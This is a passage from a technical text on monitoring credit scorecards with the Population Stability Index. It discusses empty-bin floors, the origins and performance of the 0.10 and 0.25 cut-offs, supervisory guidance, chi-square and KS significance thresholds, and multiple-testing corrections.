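Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated two samples of 10,000 customers each. The outstanding balance had the same distribution in both, and 99.2% of the two samples' shares coincided, but its PSI was infinite. They attribute this to the bin for very large balances, which had nobody in the reference sample and a few people in the current one. Their appendix gives that bin 1.1% of customers, or about 110 people, so something in the account is wrong. However, a bin that is empty in only one sample does make the PSI infinite, even when the characteristic's distribution has not changed.

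Empty bins are common when software chooses the boundaries. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* compared 1,000 values from one normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 from another, whose mean was up to 2.5 standard deviations away. With automatic bins, PSI could be calculated in only 4 of 1,800 simulated comparisons. Using four wide bins mostly solved the problem, but small samples with large shifts still often left one empty. Domino's extra bin for out-of-range values is empty in the training data by design, so after a single unusually high income, the zero has to be handled before PSI can be calculated.

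The usual answer is to replace the zero with a small number, called a floor. The choice of floor then decides the result. Suppose a bin holds nobody in the reference sample and 1% of the current sample:

| Treatment of the empty bin | What the bin adds to the PSI |
|---|---|
| None | Infinite |
| Floor of 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Floor of 0.0001 | 0.046 |
| Floor of 0.000001 | 0.092 |
| Merge with a neighbour that holds 9% of both samples | 0.001 |
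| Set the term to zero | 0 |
| Use the JS divergence, multiplied by 8 for comparison | 0.028 |

If a bin is empty in the reference sample but holds 1% of current applicants, every hundredfold cut in the floor adds another 0.046 to the PSI. Three such bins would contribute 0.14 with a floor of 0.0001 and 0.28 with a floor of 0.000001. No floor is right for every sample size. A floor of 0.0001 is equivalent to a tenth of a person in a reference sample of 1,000, but 100 people in a sample of a million. In the larger sample, an empty reference bin would therefore add less to the PSI (0.046) than a bin with 50 people in it (0.053), because the floor would count the empty bin as having 100.

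*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* replaces the fixed floor with one extra person, spread over all the bins in both samples. The correction shrinks as the samples grow, so the result doesn't depend on a manually chosen floor. But the same 1% of new applicants counts for more at a large lender than at a small one.

Setting the term for an empty bin to zero is the most dangerous remedy. Potgieter and colleagues' formula for the PSI does this whenever a bin is empty in the current sample. In the two-bin example from the previous section, the PSI reaches 0.216 when a group shrinks from 10% of borrowers to 1%. If the last 1% leave as well, the formula drops the group's term and the PSI falls to 0.011, which suggests almost no change even though the whole group has disappeared.

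Merging keeps the arithmetic safe and is sensible when a bin is empty by chance. When a group is new, however, merging hides the change inside a bin that was already well filled. Ba calls both merging and zeroing unsatisfactory and recommends the JS divergence as the default when some categories are small. The JS divergence removes the arbitrary floor, but the new group's contribution is modest and easy to overlook in the total. Whatever the PSI is, the lender could list any bin that was empty in the reference sample and now has more than a handful of people in it, because the model has no evidence about how risky those people are.

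### How many people a bin needs

Karasan and Hekimoğlu ask for at least five expected cases in every bin in both samples, or ten if the distribution is skewed. These are minimums for the chi-square approximation used to set statistical thresholds for the PSI. With 1,000 cases, a minimum of five would allow 200 bins, which is far too many.

An expected count of five applicants per bin is also too low to prevent empty bins. If a lender sorts 100 applicants into 20 equally likely bins, there is about an 11% chance that at least one bin is empty even if the population hasn't changed. With 200 applicants, and so an expected count of ten, the chance is below 0.1%.

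Guidance for building models recommends larger bins, because each one has to support an estimate of default risk. The R package smbinning defaults to 5% of the records per bin, which is 100 people in a development sample of 2,000. The documentation for another binning package, hosted on the R software site R-universe, recommends smoothing the weight of evidence for bins with fewer than about 30 observations. A lender that monitors with the model's own bins will therefore usually have enough people in the reference sample. The current sample is more likely to be too small, especially if the lender checks it every month.

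The PSI is very unstable even with ten expected cases per bin. Potgieter and colleagues give examples with 50 borrowers in five bins, where an unchanged portfolio would have ten in each. Counts of 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14 give a PSI of 0.227. Moving one borrower from the first bin to the second, which changes the counts to 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14, raises the PSI to 0.310. They cite South African banks' disclosures as evidence that portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers are common.

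For samples that are too small, Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest merging adjacent bins or using a permutation test. In a permutation test, the lender pools both samples, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the statistic each time to see how often chance alone gives a value as large as the real one. Some splits will leave a bin empty on one side, so the JS divergence is easier to use here than the PSI.

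## The fixed cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25

Most lenders judge a PSI against two fixed cut-offs. They do nothing below 0.10, look for the cause from 0.10 to 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25. Many teams colour the three ranges green, amber and red. The same cut-offs apply whether the portfolio has 50 corporate borrowers or a million card accounts, and whether the PSI is calculated with five bins or twenty.

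### Where the numbers come from

Potgieter and colleagues trace the cut-offs to an example in Lewis's 1994 book. They call the values arbitrary, citing two academic papers and an email from someone at Moody's. Nobody seems to have given a statistical argument for the cut-offs. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, complain that credit teams rely on thresholds that never came from a statistical model.

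Textbooks then brought the rule to a wider audience. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, attribute it to the 2006 first edition of Siddiqi's textbook. The monitoring steps in Ketchbrook Analytics' R package are based mainly on the second edition, *Intelligent Credit Scoring* (2017).

But banks knew the rule well before Siddiqi's first edition. The OCC printed it in its October 1996 credit card handbook as an example from "a commonly used scorecard", and noted that the scorecard's manual explains how to read the index. The cut-offs may therefore have spread through vendors' manuals as much as through books, and Lewis may have been writing down what the industry already did.

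The meaning of the upper cut-off varies from one account to another:

| Version | Upper cut-off | Meaning of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis (1994), as Potgieter and colleagues report it | 0.25 | A material change, which may require a new model |
| OCC (1996) | 0.25 | A substantial change in the population or in the bank's policies |
| Siddiqi (2006), as du Pisanie and Visagie report it | 0.25 | A large change, and the model is no longer valid |
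| Minitab | 0.2 | A severe difference between the two distributions |

The third version is too strong, because the PSI is calculated without default data and so cannot show that a model has stopped working. The OCC's version is the most careful, because it includes the possibility that the bank caused the change itself, for example by advertising to a different group.

### The case for a fixed rule

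The rule is simple enough to apply to every characteristic of every model each month, and managers can understand the result without statistical training. It also puts all models on one scale. If 5% of borrowers move from one bin to another of the same original size, the PSI is the same for a mortgage model as for a credit card model.

A third advantage is that the rule doesn't react to trivial changes in very large samples. Du Pisanie and Visagie consider 100,000 customers in ten equal bands, and suppose one band shrinks from 10% to 9.5% while the next grows to 10.5%. The PSI is 0.0005, far below either cut-off. A statistical test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag this shift in 99.9% of samples, though few lenders would want an alert about it.

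On this view, the cut-offs are meant to describe the size of a change, not to measure the evidence that one has happened. This partly answers the usual criticism that they do not fix the rate of false alarms. The criticism still matters when chance alone can push the PSI past 0.10, as it can in small samples.

The claim that the rule works on one scale is weaker, because the PSI depends on how the lender divides applicants into bands. In another of du Pisanie and Visagie's examples, ten bands that each held 10% of applicants change to hold 5% and 15% alternately. The PSI is 0.275, above the 0.25 cut-off. If the lender merges each pair of neighbouring bands, each of the five new bands holds the expected 20%, and the PSI is zero. A lender using ten bands would therefore consider a rebuild, while a lender using five would see no change in the same applicants.

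### Small portfolios

Potgieter and colleagues tested the 0.25 cut-off by simulation. They assumed a reference population spread evenly over five or ten bins, then drew a million current samples for each portfolio size and counted how often the PSI reached 0.25. In half of the simulations the population had not changed, and in the other half it had shifted just enough to have a true PSI (the value an unlimited sample would give) of 0.10.

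| Borrowers | No shift, five bins | No shift, ten bins | True PSI of 0.10, five bins | True PSI of 0.10, ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 borrowers and ten bins, an unchanged population produces a red alert (a PSI above 0.25) almost one time in four. Each bin is expected to hold only five people, and random variation is large relative to that number.

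In the right-hand columns, the true PSI is 0.10, well short of 0.25, so a red alert would be a mistake. Under Lewis's original rule, that level requires only an investigation. Potgieter and colleagues nevertheless see a second fault here, because with 500 borrowers the rule hardly ever indicates that a new model is needed, even though the population has shifted. But the drop from 54.6% to 0.03% shows that the upper cut-off becomes more accurate as the portfolio grows.

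The lower cut-off of 0.10 provides a fairer test. The simulation did not cover it, but a formula that Potgieter and colleagues cite gives a good approximation. If nothing has changed, the number of borrowers multiplied by the PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. For 100 borrowers, a PSI of 0.10 gives a product of 10. With ten bins, and so nine degrees of freedom, the product would exceed 10 about 35% of the time even if nothing had changed. If there has been a real shift, the product roughly follows a non-central chi-square distribution instead.

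| Borrowers (ten bins) | Average PSI from chance alone | Chance of 0.10 or more, no shift | Chance of 0.10 or more, true PSI of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 83% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 35% | 90% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 2% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.018 | almost zero | 71% |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | zero | 55% |

The false-alarm rates for the smallest portfolios are probably a little too low. For 50 borrowers, the same method gives a 19% chance of a false red alert, compared with 23.6% in the simulation.

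With 50 borrowers, an amber or red alert is almost as likely without a shift as with one, so it is weak evidence of a shift. With 500, an alert almost never occurs without a shift, and a true PSI of 0.10 triggers one about 70% of the time. The last column falls towards 50% as the sample grows because, when the true PSI is exactly 0.10, the estimate eventually lands above the cut-off as often as below it. Shifts further from the cut-off are easier to classify. With 500 borrowers, a true PSI of 0.05 triggers an alert about 8% of the time, and a true PSI of 0.20 does so more than 99% of the time.

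With ten bins, the 0.10 cut-off works reasonably well from about 200 borrowers upwards. Using fewer bins lowers the false-alarm rate for smaller portfolios. With five bins, it is about 29% for 50 borrowers and 4% for 100.

If the number of bins stays the same, the PSI tends to fall as the sample grows, because the part due to chance shrinks while the true PSI of a real shift does not change. Minitab tells its users the opposite, that the PSI tends to rise with sample size and larger samples may need higher thresholds.

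The real portfolios that Potgieter and colleagues publish fit this pattern. Under the fixed cut-offs, of six examples with 50 borrowers in five bins, one is green, three are amber and two are red. Of 14 examples with between 500 and 10,000 borrowers, 12 are green and two are amber. Chance alone would not easily explain five alerts among the six small portfolios, because only about three in ten unchanged portfolios of that size have a PSI of 0.10 or more. Some of the small portfolios had probably changed, or the researchers picked striking cases.

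A large lender can have the same problem if it checks too often. Burakov and Sudjianto calculated a weekly PSI for the number of credit enquiries in a set of loan applications from the consumer lender Home Credit. The PSI spiked in April 2020, when lockdowns had cut some weeks to as few as 82 applications. With ten bins, chance alone would give a week that small an average PSI of about 0.11, which is above the 0.10 cut-off. However, they used only a tenth of the data, and if the 82 comes from that subset, the lender's own weekly figures would have been much steadier.

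### Large portfolios

Du Pisanie and Visagie repeated the no-shift test at sample sizes more typical of South African retail lending. They simulated a million samples at each of four sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 customers), using ten bands. No sample reached a PSI of 0.10, and the same was true when they used five or twenty bands with 100,000 customers.

They count the lack of false alarms against the rule, because a statistical test should have a known, non-zero false alarm rate. A lender might reasonably be pleased to have none. It matters more which real changes produce a PSI below 0.10, because in a large portfolio the rule will miss those every month, however strong the evidence for them.

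One of their examples shows how large such a change can be. It starts with ten equal bands, then one falls to 5% of customers and another rises to 15%, which gives a PSI of 0.055. In a portfolio of 100,000, that is a net movement of 5,000 people, but the result is green at any sample size. If the shrinking band is the safest and the growing one the riskiest, the average PD rises from 5.75% to 6.73%, using the fictional PDs from the earlier ten-bin table. The lender should then expect about 975 more defaults, an increase of 17%.

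In a portfolio of 10,000 borrowers from Potgieter and colleagues' data, each of the 20 bins should hold 500 people. Two hold only 150 and 170, about a third of the expected number, yet the PSI is 0.106, just above the 0.10 cut-off for amber.

The cut-offs are easier to interpret when scores are normally distributed and the mean shifts while the spread stays the same. The PSI without bins then equals the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A PSI of 0.10 corresponds to a shift of about 0.32 standard deviations, and 0.25 to a shift of exactly 0.5. There is no evidence that Lewis chose 0.25 because it corresponds to half a standard deviation.

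For the scores in the previous section, which have a standard deviation of 60 points and odds that double every 20, those moves are 19 and 30 points. If scores fall, a typical applicant's odds of repaying are about 52% of their old level when the PSI reaches 0.10, and about 35% when it reaches 0.25. With ten bins, the scores have to fall slightly further before the PSI reaches each cut-off. The model may still predict the extra defaults correctly, but a lender would surely want to know about such a change before the PSI reached 0.25.

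For a lender with thousands of borrowers, 0.25 is therefore too high to be the main alert, and even 0.10 may be too high for a score that decides who gets a loan. For a lender with 50 borrowers, both cut-offs are too low unless it uses very few bins. A cut-off that changes with sample size can fix the problem for small lenders, but a large lender still needs another way to decide how much change matters.

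### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors have mentioned these statistics for decades but have rarely given numerical cut-offs for them. The OCC's 1996 handbook does, but only to illustrate how to read one scorecard's index, not as a requirement.

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for national banks, classed population stability reports as "front-end" reports, which a bank can produce soon after a model goes live and use as an early warning. "Back-end" reports, such as those on late payments, come later. The bulletin set no cut-off for the stability report and referred banks to the 1996 handbook for a description of the report.

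The OCC's advice on timing was more useful than a cut-off. The agency told banks to report only as often as they could collect enough loans for a valid statistical analysis. For small lenders that could mean every 6 to 12 months or longer, while large ones should report at least quarterly. A bank with 50 new loans a month that followed this advice would avoid most of the false alarms in the tables above. The OCC also warned that small changes in the mix of applicants may be random or seasonal.

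The FDIC took a similar approach in its 2007 manual. Its examiners do not generally need to know the details of the PSI, chi-square or KS tests, but they should expect a bank's managers to be able to explain the ones they use. The manual also wrongly describes the PSI as a measure of erosion in a model's predictive power.

On 17 April 2026 the US agencies replaced much of this material. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin and its appendix on monitoring. The OCC did not withdraw its credit card handbook, whose 2021 edition includes an appendix on credit scoring. The three agencies also issued new joint guidance, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and known as SR 26-2. It replaces SR 11-7, which had applied since 2011.

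SR 26-2 calls for ongoing monitoring of whether a model still performs as expected when a bank's products, clients, data or markets change. It does not name the PSI or any other statistic, and sets no cut-off. For comparing a model's output with actual outcomes, it refers to the bank's own performance thresholds. How often a bank should report depends on the type of model, its importance and the availability of new data. SR 26-2 drops the 1997 link between reporting frequency and sample size.

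SR 26-2 is also not enforceable. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank that uses 0.10 and 0.25 is therefore making its own choice, and should be able to explain why those values suit its portfolio.

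The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has more formal reporting rules. Its *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require these banks to submit validation results for every approved internal model of credit, market and counterparty risk. Its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) cover the credit models, with separate sections for PDs and for the share of a loan lost after default.

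Potgieter and colleagues cite several rules that require a bank's current population to resemble the one used to build its capital models: the 2019 instructions, the ECB's guide to internal models, SR 11-7 (which no longer applies) and a 2022 guidance note from the South African Reserve Bank. To comply, a bank has to decide how much the two populations may differ.

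## Thresholds set from sampling error

Two samples drawn from the same population almost never match exactly, so the PSI is almost always above zero even when nothing has changed. A lender can calculate the range of PSI values that chance produces and set its threshold so that chance alone exceeds it only, say, one time in 20. Such a threshold depends on the size of both samples and the number of bins, whereas the fixed cut-offs stay the same.

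### How large a PSI chance produces

Suppose the population has not changed and one bin holds 10% of it. In a reference sample of 500 people, that bin will hold about 50, with a standard deviation of 6.7 people, or 1.3 percentage points. The bin's share of a current sample of 500 varies just as much, so the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

Getting from one bin to the whole PSI takes four steps:

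1. When the changes are small, the PSI is close to the sum over bins of (c − r)² ÷ p, where r and c are the bin's shares of the two samples and p is its true share of the population.
2. If the samples are independent, the variance of c − r is p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m).
3. Dividing by p shows that a bin adds (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) to the PSI on average. The values of 1 − p add up to B − 1, so the average PSI is (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m).
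4. In large samples each difference is roughly normally distributed, and a sum of squared normal variables follows a chi-square distribution. The shares in each sample must add up to 1, so only B − 1 of the differences can vary freely.

With no shift, the PSI is approximately (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten bins (B = 10) and 500 people in each sample (n = m = 500), its average is 9 × 0.004 = 0.036. KL divergence is about half the PSI and JS divergence about an eighth, as they also are for small real shifts.

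The result is much older than its use in credit scoring. Potgieter and colleagues find it in Kullback's textbook *Information Theory and Statistics*. Zografos (1993) proved a similar chi-square result for a family of divergences when they are used to test whether two variables are independent. Comparing two samples is such a test, because it checks whether a person's bin is independent of the sample they came from.

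Credit scorers mostly learned of thresholds set from sampling error through Yurdakul's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, and a 2020 article by Yurdakul and Naranjo, which gave thresholds based on sample size and number of bins. In 2026 Karasan and Hekimoğlu derived the equivalents for Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence, and Ba covered further divergences.

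### The thresholds

A chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 16.92 5% of the time, so the 5% threshold for ten bins is 16.92 × (1/n + 1/m).

| People in each sample | PSI threshold | KL threshold | JS threshold | Chance that the PSI reaches 0.10 with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.338 | 0.169 | 0.042 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.169 | 0.085 | 0.021 | 35% |
| 500 | 0.068 | 0.034 | 0.0085 | 0.3% |
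| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.0042 | almost zero |
| 10,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 | zero |

With ten bins, the 5% significance threshold for PSI equals 0.10 only when each sample has about 338 people, and 0.25 only when each has about 135. The threshold also depends on the number of bins. With 500 people in each sample, it is 0.038 for five bins and 0.121 for twenty. A PSI of 0.10 would be strong evidence of a shift with five bins, but with twenty, chance produces one that large about 16% of the time.

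A large reference sample can't remove the sampling error in a small current one. Ba reproduces a table from Yurdakul and Naranjo in which the threshold for 100 current applicants falls from 0.338 to 0.186 when the reference sample grows from 100 to 1,000. That threshold stays above 0.169 however large the reference sample becomes.

The ten-bin portfolio of 2,000 borrowers has a PSI of 0.025, which is green under the 0.10 rule. If the reference sample also had 2,000 people, the 5% threshold would be 0.017, and an unchanged population would produce a PSI of 0.025 or more only 0.3% of the time. The test would therefore reject the hypothesis of no change, as it would with any reference sample of more than about 1,020 people.

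### One sample or two

The one-sample version of the formula treats the reference shares as exact and allows for sampling error only in the current shares. The 1/n term therefore disappears, and the threshold for ten bins is 16.92 ÷ m, or 0.0085 for the portfolio of 2,000.

The previous section's false-alarm rates for small portfolios all used the one-sample version. For 100 borrowers in ten bins, the rate rises from 35% to 83% if the reference sample also has only 100 people.

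Using the one-sample threshold when both samples contain sampling error causes many false alarms. When the samples are the same size, chance produces a PSI twice as large as the formula assumes. Ba calculates that with five bins the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 31.5%, and simulations with 1,000 observations in each sample gave 31.6%. The rate is higher with more bins, at about 49% with ten and 72% with twenty. It falls slowly as the reference sample grows, and is still about 8% with ten bins and a reference ten times the size of the current sample.

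The opposite mistake, using the two-sample threshold when the reference is exact, hides shifts. For equal samples, that threshold is twice as high as it should be, and with ten bins the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.01%. The choice of threshold changes the result for many of the 20 portfolios that Potgieter and colleagues publish. The next table shows how many each rule would flag.

| Borrowers | Portfolios | PSI of 0.10 or more | Above the 5% threshold, one-sample | Above the 5% threshold, two equal samples |
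|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (five bins) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 500 (ten bins) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2,000 (ten bins) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 (twenty bins) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Both chi-square versions flag fewer small portfolios than the fixed rule does, and more large ones. Potgieter and colleagues use the two-sample thresholds to evaluate the PSI, although their own method treats the reference as fixed. This makes the PSI test look less sensitive than it would if its thresholds also treated the reference as fixed.

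The one-sample and two-sample formulas are easy to confuse. Karasan and Hekimoğlu report an average PSI of 0.0183 for pairs of samples of 500, about half the 0.036 that the two-sample formula gives. Comparing a single sample of 500 with an exact reference produces their figure, so their simulation probably kept the reference shares fixed. In an applied example with 1,000 simulated borrowers, they use a 5% threshold of 0.0991, while the two-sample formula gives 0.034. The mistake does not affect their conclusion, because the smallest PSI in the example was 0.28.

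Most lenders need the two-sample version, because a scorecard's development data are themselves a sample. This is true even if the lender cuts ten bins so that each holds exactly 10% of the reference sample. The boundaries come from that sample, so a bin may hold 9% or 11% of the population, and the sampling error is just as large as it would be in the shares of bins set in advance.

The one-sample version can make sense if a lender wants to know whether current applicants differ from the particular people the model was built on, rather than whether the population has changed. The argument for it is that the model learned from those people. A lender using it can expect alerts that arise only because the development sample was unrepresentative.

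### How often the tests are right

Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the thresholds by simulation. They drew pairs of samples from normal distributions and counted how often each statistic exceeded its 5% threshold, first with identical distributions and then with the second mean a quarter of a standard deviation higher. That shift equals 15 points on the earlier score scale.

| Observations in each sample | False alarms: PSI | False alarms: KL | False alarms: JS | Power: PSI | Power: KL | Power: JS |
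|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.6% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 32% | 32% | 27% |
| 400 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| 600 | 4.3% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 800 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

They advise using the chi-square thresholds only when the smaller sample has at least 400 observations, and prefer the JS divergence below that. False-alarm rates were highest when the samples differed in size. With 200 observations in one sample and 1,000 in the other, the rate reached 7.1% for KL divergence and 6.4% for the PSI.

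The choice of statistic makes little difference at sample sizes above 400. At 200, the JS divergence raises fewer false alarms than the PSI but misses more real shifts, so it acts much like the PSI with a slightly higher threshold. Power should rise with sample size but is flat between 600 and 800, which may be because the histogram bins changed between runs.

The fixed rule would usually miss this shift. The shift's true PSI is about 0.06 with ten bins, and with 1,000 people in each sample, the sample PSI would reach 0.10 only about 17% of the time. The chi-square test detects the shift more than 95% of the time.

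A lender can estimate in advance how many people it needs to detect a shift. With ten bins and two samples of equal size, an 80% chance of detection requires about 31 divided by the true PSI people in each sample, or roughly 310 for a PSI of 0.10 and 1,600 for 0.02. If the reference distribution is effectively exact, half as many current applicants are enough. Ba advises against treating a PSI below the threshold as evidence of no drift unless the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest shift that matters. At 200 people per sample, the test misses two thirds of quarter-standard-deviation shifts, so a result below the threshold is weak evidence of no drift.

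In smaller samples, the chi-square formula becomes less accurate. Potgieter and colleagues simulated an unchanged population in five bins, with samples as small as 20. The average PSI was up to 8% higher than the formula predicts, and its variance was off by up to 30%. The chi-square divergence follows the same distribution and was much steadier. A lender with few borrowers could therefore use the chi-square divergence instead of the PSI, multiplying it by the sample size in the same way.

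*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* instead gives the PSI a standard error. It adds up, over the bins, the squared change in share times (1 ÷ reference count + 1 ÷ current count), and takes the square root. It divides the PSI by this standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. That test does not work, because with no shift the ratio is roughly the square root of the chi-square variable from the earlier formula. Comparing the ratio with the usual 1.96 is therefore the same as comparing the chi-square variable with 3.84, and with ten bins an unchanged population would fail about 92% of the time. Ba explains that the normal approximation breaks down when nothing has changed because the variance it relies on falls to zero.

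When there is a real shift, the formula's standard error is also too small. It is roughly half the correct value because the formula allows for error in the logarithm but treats the change in share as exact. For the portfolio of 2,000 and a reference sample of the same size, the formula gives 0.005, while the correct value is about 0.010. With the correct value, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.005 to 0.045.

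### The threshold for the KS statistic

The KS test has its own formula for samples of raw, unbinned scores. With no shift, the chance that the KS statistic exceeds x × √(1/n + 1/m) is close to 2e^(−2x²). Setting this to 5% gives x = 1.36, so the threshold is

KS threshold = 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

The KS threshold is 0.192 for two samples of 100, 0.086 for 500, 0.061 for 1,000 and 0.019 for 10,000. When the sample sizes quadruple, the KS threshold halves and the PSI threshold falls to a quarter. The two tests gain sensitivity at a similar rate because the PSI grows roughly with the square of a change.

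The portfolio of 2,000 has a KS statistic of 0.071, above the threshold of 0.043 for two samples of that size. If its ten shares were in the mixed order shown earlier, the KS statistic would be 0.015, below the threshold, but the PSI and its test would be unchanged.

The coefficient 1.36 applies when the gap between the running totals can peak at any score. With binned data, the lender can measure the gap only at the bin boundaries, so the largest measured gap tends to be smaller and the threshold is too high. For a characteristic with two equally common categories, the false-alarm rate is about 0.7% instead of the intended 5%. With an 80–20 split, it is below 0.1%, and with ten equal bins it is no more than 2.5%. The right threshold depends on the share of the reference sample in each bin, so no single number can replace 1.36.

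Du Pisanie and colleagues show how large the error can be with a development sample of 100,000 clients, 50% of whom are men, and a later sample of the same size, 50.5% of whom are men. The KS statistic is 0.005. The table compares the p-value, the probability that chance alone produces a gap at least this large, from the classical formula and from a calculation that allows for there being only two categories.

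| | Classical formula | Allowing for two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Reference shares treated as exact | 1.3% | 0.15% |
| Reference shares treated as a sample | 16% | 2.5% |

Du Pisanie and colleagues report a p-value of 0.15% because they treat the reference as exact. Their development data are a sample, so 2.5% is the better figure. Nothing would have looked unusual under the classical formula. Either way, a change of half a percentage point is too small to matter to most lenders.

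Du Pisanie and colleagues got their p-value by simulation, which works for any statistic and any set of bins:

1. Draw m people at random, using the reference shares as the probabilities of landing in each bin.
2. Calculate the statistic for this simulated sample.
3. Repeat many times. They used a million repetitions for the KS example.
4. Sort the results. The value that 95% of them fall below is the 5% threshold.
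5. To get a p-value, count what share of the simulated results are at least as large as the real one.

The simulated samples have the same bins as the real one, so the largest gap can appear only at the same boundaries, and the threshold is right for them. This is a one-sample test. For a two-sample test, a lender can use the permutation test described earlier, which reshuffles the pooled records to allow for sampling error in both samples. Either method also corrects the PSI threshold when samples are small, as long as a simulated sample with an infinite PSI counts as larger than the real result.

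A lender using standard software may have to request the simulation. Arnold and Emerson's *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions* (2011) describes a KS test for discrete data in the statistics language R. For larger samples, unless the user requests simulation, it uses the classical formula, which gives p-values that are too high. R's own two-sample test has a similar default, according to the R Project's manual. It runs the exact calculation, which allows for tied values, only if the product of the two sample sizes is less than 10,000, so two samples of 100 are already too large. Another R package, KSgeneral, calculates p-values for discrete data without simulation, according to RDocumentation.

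### Many checks at once

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each check, so a lender that tests 30 characteristics every month makes 360 checks a year and should expect 18 false alarms even if nothing changes. If the characteristics are independent, about 79% of months will have at least one false alarm.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran such a test on US census records. Each day for 30 days, a program drew a random batch from the reference data, so nothing had drifted, and checked 14 features. It raised an alarm if any feature's PSI exceeded 0.2. With batches of 50 or 100 people, it raised an alarm nearly every day.

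| People in the daily batch | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

These rates are much higher than the chi-square formula predicts. For 14 independent features, each with ten well-filled bins, and a batch of 100, the formula predicts an alarm on about seven days in 30, but there were alarms on 29. This is probably because some census features, such as country of birth, have rare categories that are often empty in a small batch. Checking many characteristics makes it likely that at least one has this problem.

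The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of checks. With 30 characteristics, each one has to reach a p-value of 0.17%, and the PSI threshold for ten bins rises by 57%, for example from 0.034 to 0.053 with two samples of 1,000. The higher threshold reduces power, so a characteristic with a true PSI of 0.03 would trigger an alert about 34% of the time instead of about 78%.

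The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Ba recommends, is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the share of alerts that are false, rather than the chance of even one false alert. The lender sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/30 of 5%, the second with 2/30 of 5%, and so on. It then flags the characteristic with the last p-value that is within its limit, and all those earlier in the list.

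Suppose a lender divides each of 30 characteristics into ten bins and has 1,000 people in each sample. The table lists the six highest PSIs, and the other 24 are 0.030 or less.

| Rank | PSI | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0700 | 0.006% | 0.17% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0485 | 0.39% | 0.33% | No |
| 3 | 0.0480 | 0.43% | 0.50% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0440 | 0.89% | 0.67% | No |
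| 5 | 0.0380 | 2.5% | 0.83% | No |
| 6 | 0.0350 | 4.1% | 1.00% | No |

Without a correction, the lender would investigate all six characteristics. With Bonferroni, it would investigate only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first three, because the third is within its limit and the method also flags every characteristic ranked above it, including the second, which missed its own limit. On average, no more than 5% of the characteristics flagged this way should be false alarms. In a month when nothing has changed, the chance of any alert is at most 5%, so the lender should see a month with only false alerts less than once a year.

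Ba notes that the 5% limit holds when the tests are independent, but characteristics such as income and occupation are related. The limit is also known to hold when the tests are positively related, so this is not usually a serious problem.

Ba also simulated 20 features, five of which had shifted. Bonferroni detected 61% of the shifted features and Benjamini-Hochberg 91%. Benjamini-Hochberg is the more powerful method, but the gap is probably exaggerated, because the shifts had a true PSI of about 0.10 and both methods should have detected nearly all of them with 1,000 observations in each sample.

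None of these corrections accounts for repeated testing over time. A lender compares every month's applicants with the same reference sample, so if that sample is unrepresentative by chance, the same error affects every comparison. Suppose the reference and monthly samples are the same size and each characteristic has ten bins. For the most unrepresentative 5% of reference samples, the two-sample test will raise a false alarm in at least 18% of months. Two alerts in a row for the same characteristic are therefore weaker evidence of drift than they seem. A larger reference sample reduces the problem, and is easy to create if the lender kept more development data than it used.

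### When the same accounts are in both samples

All of these formulas assume that the two samples contain different people. That is usually true of applicants, but when a lender re-scores its existing accounts, many of the same borrowers appear in both samples. An account that stays in the same bin adds equally to both shares, so its effect cancels out. Chance differences come only from accounts that have entered or left the bin.

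If the samples are the same size and no shared account has changed bins, overlap reduces the PSI that chance produces by the percentage of accounts shared. With 80% of accounts in both samples, it is a fifth of what the two-sample formula predicts. For 10,000 accounts in each sample and ten bins, the correct threshold falls from 0.0034 to 0.0007.

Potgieter and colleagues chose the one-sample version for their method partly because samples can share accounts, but that version is only correct if about half the accounts are shared.

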